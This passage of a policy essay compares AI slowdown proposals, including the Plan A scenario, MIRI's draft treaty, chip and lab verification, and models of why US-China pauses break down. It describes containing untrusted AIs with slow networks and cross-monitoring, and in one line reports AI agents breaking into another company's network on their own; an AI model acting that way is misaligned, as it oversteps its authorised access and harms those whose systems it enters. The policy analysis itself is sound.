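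Critics who want stronger regulation make a similar charge for the opposite reason. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the leaders of two trade unions called a June draft of the FRONTIER Act "a giveaway to the AI industry" because it would have blocked state laws. On this view, companies want a weak federal law that prevents stricter state laws.

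These critics' best evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than under existing law. The draft applied only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November principles are considerably stronger. The episode suggests that lawmakers should judge the company by the text it gives them, and that public criticism can improve that text.

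Sacks's charge doesn't explain why groups with no AI models to sell also want regulation. In September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and many others signed a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). They asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

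Whether a speed limit protects the leaders also depends on its design. Embedded evaluators and licences cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. But a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier restricts the leaders and lets everyone behind them catch up, so a company trying to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to choose it.

### Giving the government the power to stop AI

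A government could use its power to block dangerous models against a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project thinks risk ceilings are the most open to this abuse because they depend on assessors' judgement, and nobody could prove that an unfavourable judgement was biased. A compute limit applies to every company in the same way. Officials could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but the violation would be easier to prove.

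After Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude in early 2026, the president told federal agencies to stop using its technology. He would have had much more leverage if he could also have halted the company's training runs. To prevent abuse of this power, Amodei would limit it to specified risks and make officials follow a well-defined procedure, so that they can't act arbitrarily or in secret. The SAFE AI Act would likewise provide due process and allow emergency powers only against "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

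These safeguards make abuse harder, but they also make the limit slower to change. Fixed numbers in a statute leave officials little room to favour particular companies, but they would soon be out of date, and Congress could not easily relax them if China caught up. CAISI could adjust its bounds in weeks. That speed is useful in a race, but risky if an administration wants to punish a company.

Amodei also fears what a government could do with powerful AI, such as watch every citizen or command a drone army that obeys unlawful orders. He wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons. A speed limit would give Congress more time to write rules for that oversight, but only if it also covered the models that companies build for the government.

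## An agreement between the United States and China

A country that limits just its own companies can slow down only until a rival catches up. An agreement that also bound the rival would remove that deadline, and two groups have proposed detailed terms for one. Both want the United States and China to limit AI development together and inspect each other's chips, but they disagree about how capable AI should become before development stops.

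### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its design for an agreement as a year-by-year story called Plan A. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

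Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). After the agreement, existing companies keep training and selling models, but only in data centres that both countries can audit. The two countries limit how capable the models may be, and raise the limit at the same time and rate. Companies also publish all their AI research, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* predicts would let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. A forum post, *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes this as the core of the plan, because the governments would use the research they saw to decide on the rules.

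By 2035 the models are as capable as human geniuses, but nobody can be sure that they are aligned, so people keep them in data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do. Huge numbers of copies work on alignment. When people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no government can start a war or break the agreement. Human governments keep control of everyday policy.

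Change would still feel fast under this slowdown. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Alexander gives three reasons not to pause for much longer. First, arms control agreements break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Second, a country might have hidden some chips, which after a decade or so could be enough for a secret intelligence explosion. Third, as chips and methods improve, dangerous models will eventually need so little hardware that inspectors cannot find it.

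### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop much earlier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt AI before it can automate AI research, and to maintain the halt for decades if necessary. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

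- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, training is illegal.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP**, a company needs approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, anyone may train a model freely.

The treaty would set a low limit on training compute. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

Under the agreement, nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A small laboratory could therefore break the rules without a large data centre, though only slowly.

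A limit on training compute weakens as methods improve. If better methods doubled every year what each operation achieved, then in five years a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

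The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council, which other powerful countries could join. Scher and colleagues think nearly every country must eventually take part. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps two years before someone else did. Members would pressure countries outside the treaty with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a superintelligence project if nothing else worked.

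### What the two designs permit and assume

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Allowed up to a rising ceiling, then a pause at the level of top human experts | None trained with more than 10^24 FLOP |
| AI research | Open to everyone | Illegal if it leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
| Chips | In licensed data centres that both countries audit | In monitored facilities, except for groups of 16 or fewer |
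| End of the pause | 2040 in the scenario | When people can build superintelligence safely |
| Main assumption | People can contain AI as able as top experts and get useful alignment work from it | Governments can hold back AI research, possibly for decades |

Plan A and MIRI's treaty differ mainly over using AI to solve alignment. Plan A would give safety researchers far more help, but people would spend years alongside enormous numbers of very capable AIs that they did not fully trust. MIRI's treaty avoids that danger but leaves most of the work to humans and weaker models. It may be too late for the treaty to work as designed, because AI already does part of Anthropic's research. Existing models would remain in use, so inspectors would have to stop them from doing forbidden research.

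The two designs also treat research in opposite ways. Plan A would have all of it published, which makes it harder for a company to gain a secret lead but also lets a hidden project use the results. Plan A would limit this problem by raising capability mainly through extra compute, not better methods. The other design would ban the research, which denies a hidden project this help, but inspectors would find the ban harder to check than a limit on chips, which they can count.

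Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurting financial markets and exposing sensitive information to inspectors. Plan A has similar drawbacks, but it would probably preserve more of AI's benefits because AI would keep getting more capable for several years.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario has no deal until 2029, which already looks late because the project now thinks AI may well beat top experts before 2028. Larsen and Dean hope to gain a year from a compute cap, and they suggest using that year to set up either Plan A or MIRI's agreement, which they call Plan S.

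### Checking chips and data centres

Inspectors would start with chips because they are easier to find than ideas. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that frontier training needs huge amounts of compute, usually in large data centres. The amount used for training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Verification would have five steps:

1. **Count new chips.** Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Both countries would send auditors to these factories and allow sales only to licensed customers.
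2. **Find the old ones.** Sales records show where most chips went. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of them.
3. **Keep them in place.** Inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes. Later, chips might be able to prove their own location remotely.
4. **Check what they do.** Inspectors find out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones, and whether any training is within the limits.
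5. **Search for hidden sites.** Governments look for unexplained electricity use, study satellite images and listen to whistleblowers.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a commentary on MIRI's treaty, compares the fourth step to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A country without nuclear weapons may have nuclear material if the agency can confirm that the country uses it peacefully. Similarly, a country could keep its AI chips if inspectors could see what it used them for.

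This is also the hardest step. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. Writing as a non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting down data centres until the equipment was ready. Customers would then lose existing AI services, which would make a pause much more expensive.

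### Inspecting whole laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that human inspectors could verify compliance with an agreement without new equipment. Under this proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question staff and examine the hardware.

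Most AI companies already record much of this information for their own purposes. To enforce a ban on AI that improves itself without people, inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most compute and limit how long agents work unsupervised. They could also check which skills a company was training its models in. A company trying to hide a large training run would have to deceive people who could see its logs and visit its data centres.

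One objection is that inspectors would learn how to build better AI. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal these secrets easily. That is plausible today, but American companies are trying to improve their security, and the more it improves, the more they would lose by letting inspectors in. China would probably learn more from inspections than the United States would, because its companies are behind.

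Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads in person for more than two decades, according to Choussat and Khoja. But counting warheads reveals little about how to build them, whereas an inspector who reads an AI company's code could learn a better training method and bring it back to their own country.

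Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, doubts that the comparison works at all. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that inspectors can't examine an AI model the way they can examine a nuclear reactor. He also notes that the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei within a year after the United States tightened its chip controls. The difficulty of examining models is less of a problem for whole-laboratory inspection, which examines the people and computers that produce them. SMIC's progress shows that any chip count would have to include China's own factories.

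### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Even good inspections take time to catch a cheat, and governments need time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how quickly this time runs out. His model has a leading country and a follower six months behind, whose monthly progress is

follower's progress = own research + 0.106 × gap

The second term is what the follower learns from the leader, and at first it accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If only the leader stops, the follower learns less from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

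If both countries stop, the gap stays the same, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. After two years, each country has 16 times as much compute. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower that secretly restarts can do its own research four times as fast as before. The table uses Gan's equations.

| Months into the pause | Compute compared with the start | Time a secret programme needs to reach the frontier |
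|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 12 months |
| 12 | 4 times | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 16 times | 5.7 months |
| 36 | 64 times | 3.5 months |

The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs to deter its rival. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than a country gains from the deal once a secret programme would need less than 6.9 months to finish, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, the pause can last until month 25.5. Without that commitment, halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would make the deal unworkable from the start.

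A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So a deal is harder to keep between countries with similar resources. Gan chose illustrative values for what each country gains and what monitoring costs. He also leaves out the harm a country could suffer from revealing secrets to a rival's inspectors.

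Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far longer than any of these limits. But Gan assumes that the secret programme uses all of its country's computing power, whereas Plan A's inspectors are supposed to leave at most 1.5 per cent hidden. If a programme started the pause with only that 1.5 per cent and could never add more, it would take about 33 months to reach the frontier under Gan's equations, however late it began. Keeping chips out of hidden sites therefore matters more than limiting the total number in the world.

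Growing compute is a bigger problem if a country breaks the deal openly, throws out the inspectors and takes over its monitored data centres. It could use all the chips accumulated during the pause. The other country would know at once and could restart too, but both would be racing with far more compute than before. The AI Futures Project proposes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Judging by the name, each country could destroy the other's chips, which would make breaking the deal openly much less attractive. The countries could also agree to limit how many chips they make, though this would reduce economic growth somewhat.

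Gan's model also gives a reason to prefer an agreement over some limits that America adopts alone. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling or a ban on using the newest models for AI research makes the leader safer but increases the danger to the world. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI of its own.

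### When both countries would choose to pause

An agreement lasts longest if neither country wants to break it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, whose co-authors include Anthony Aguirre, organiser of the 2023 pause letter, examine when this is true. In their game, each of two countries either races to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses until it is safe. The outcome depends on four things:

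- **The winner's advantage, *W*,** which is 0 if losing the race costs a country nothing and 1 if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control, *C*,** compared with the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- **The capability gap** between the leader and the follower.
- **Technological uncertainty**, or how unsure the countries are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

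If *C* is high enough, each country pauses whatever the other does, and if it is low, both race. At values in between, a mutual pause and a mutual race can each be stable, as in the stag hunt between companies. When one country is well ahead, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a last chance to overtake.

A simplified version with two equally capable countries shows how these factors interact. A country gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival does, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe. If both pause, each is equally likely to win later, which is worth 1 − *W*/2. Suppose instead that one country races alone and wins with probability *q*. Racing is then worth

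*q*(0.85 − 0.15*C*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *W*)

A mutual pause is stable when this is less than 1 − *W*/2.

| Winner's advantage, *W* | Chance that a lone racer wins, *q* | A mutual pause is stable if *C* exceeds | A country pauses even if its rival races if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.3 | Never |
| 1 | 70% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 1.3 | Never |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain because losing does a country less harm. Uncertainty also helps, because a country that breaks the pause can't be sure of winning. Roussel and colleagues find the same two effects in their full model.

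These thresholds are low for something as bad as human extinction, but they depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk. If a government thinks the risk is only 1 per cent, the threshold in the first row rises from 2.3 to 49. Roussel and colleagues argue that people are becoming more worried, and cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe. But a pause is stable only if the leaders of both countries believe in the danger and each believes that the other does too.

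### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government welcomed Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, according to TechRadar. President Trump said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said such talk would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

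China had some reason to be suspicious. In his essay, Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and wanted to pair American restraint with tighter export controls. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to slow China down. Beijing's answer doesn't show how China would respond to a deal that limited both countries equally.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September for a summit with AI at the top of its agenda because of fears of catastrophe. Before the visit, the Atlantic Council published *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), though the rest of its headline advised against counting the two leaders out.

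At their summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the dialogue will cover both the risks and the benefits of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), saw no major breakthroughs but quoted a Chinese analyst who welcomed the emphasis on regular contact between officials.

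A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. But on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump had ordered the dialogue. It would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks were still due that month, and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

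An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it wouldn't slow AI development. It could help, for instance, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Amir prefers such channels to a pause because each country benefits from having one even if it distrusts the other.

### Whether a deal is realistic

Some critics of Plan A think it explains inspections much better than it explains politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it half a deal because it has no procedure for making joint decisions. If one government thought it was safe to raise the capability ceiling and the other didn't, inspectors could tell them how capable the models were but couldn't settle the disagreement.

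In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that an American president can't simply order companies to move their chips and admit Chinese inspectors. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts can block the orders. He also thinks Plan A underestimates how much AI could strengthen the Communist Party's hold on China. The first objection also applies to MIRI's treaty, and more strongly to its research ban.

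Amir's main doubt is about trust, because a country would have to hold back today without knowing whether its rival was doing the same. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, replies that a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each country needs only enough confidence that the other is also restrained. Inspections are meant to provide that confidence, so the disagreement is about whether they would work.

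Alexander thinks China might agree to a deal because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The same gap makes a deal less attractive to Americans who want to save their lead for later. Choussat and Khoja expect a crisis to change minds in both governments, because mass unemployment, terrorism or rogue AI would hurt both countries wherever the AI came from. They think China would have a strong incentive to accept if the United States then slowed its own companies and offered mutual inspections. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has come to favour a similar order, in which the United States sets its own rules first and invites China to match them.

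Governments could prepare before they agree on any limit. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use the new dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare for verification. If the monitoring equipment takes one or two years to develop, a government that orders it only in a crisis will have to rely on human inspectors or switch data centres off.
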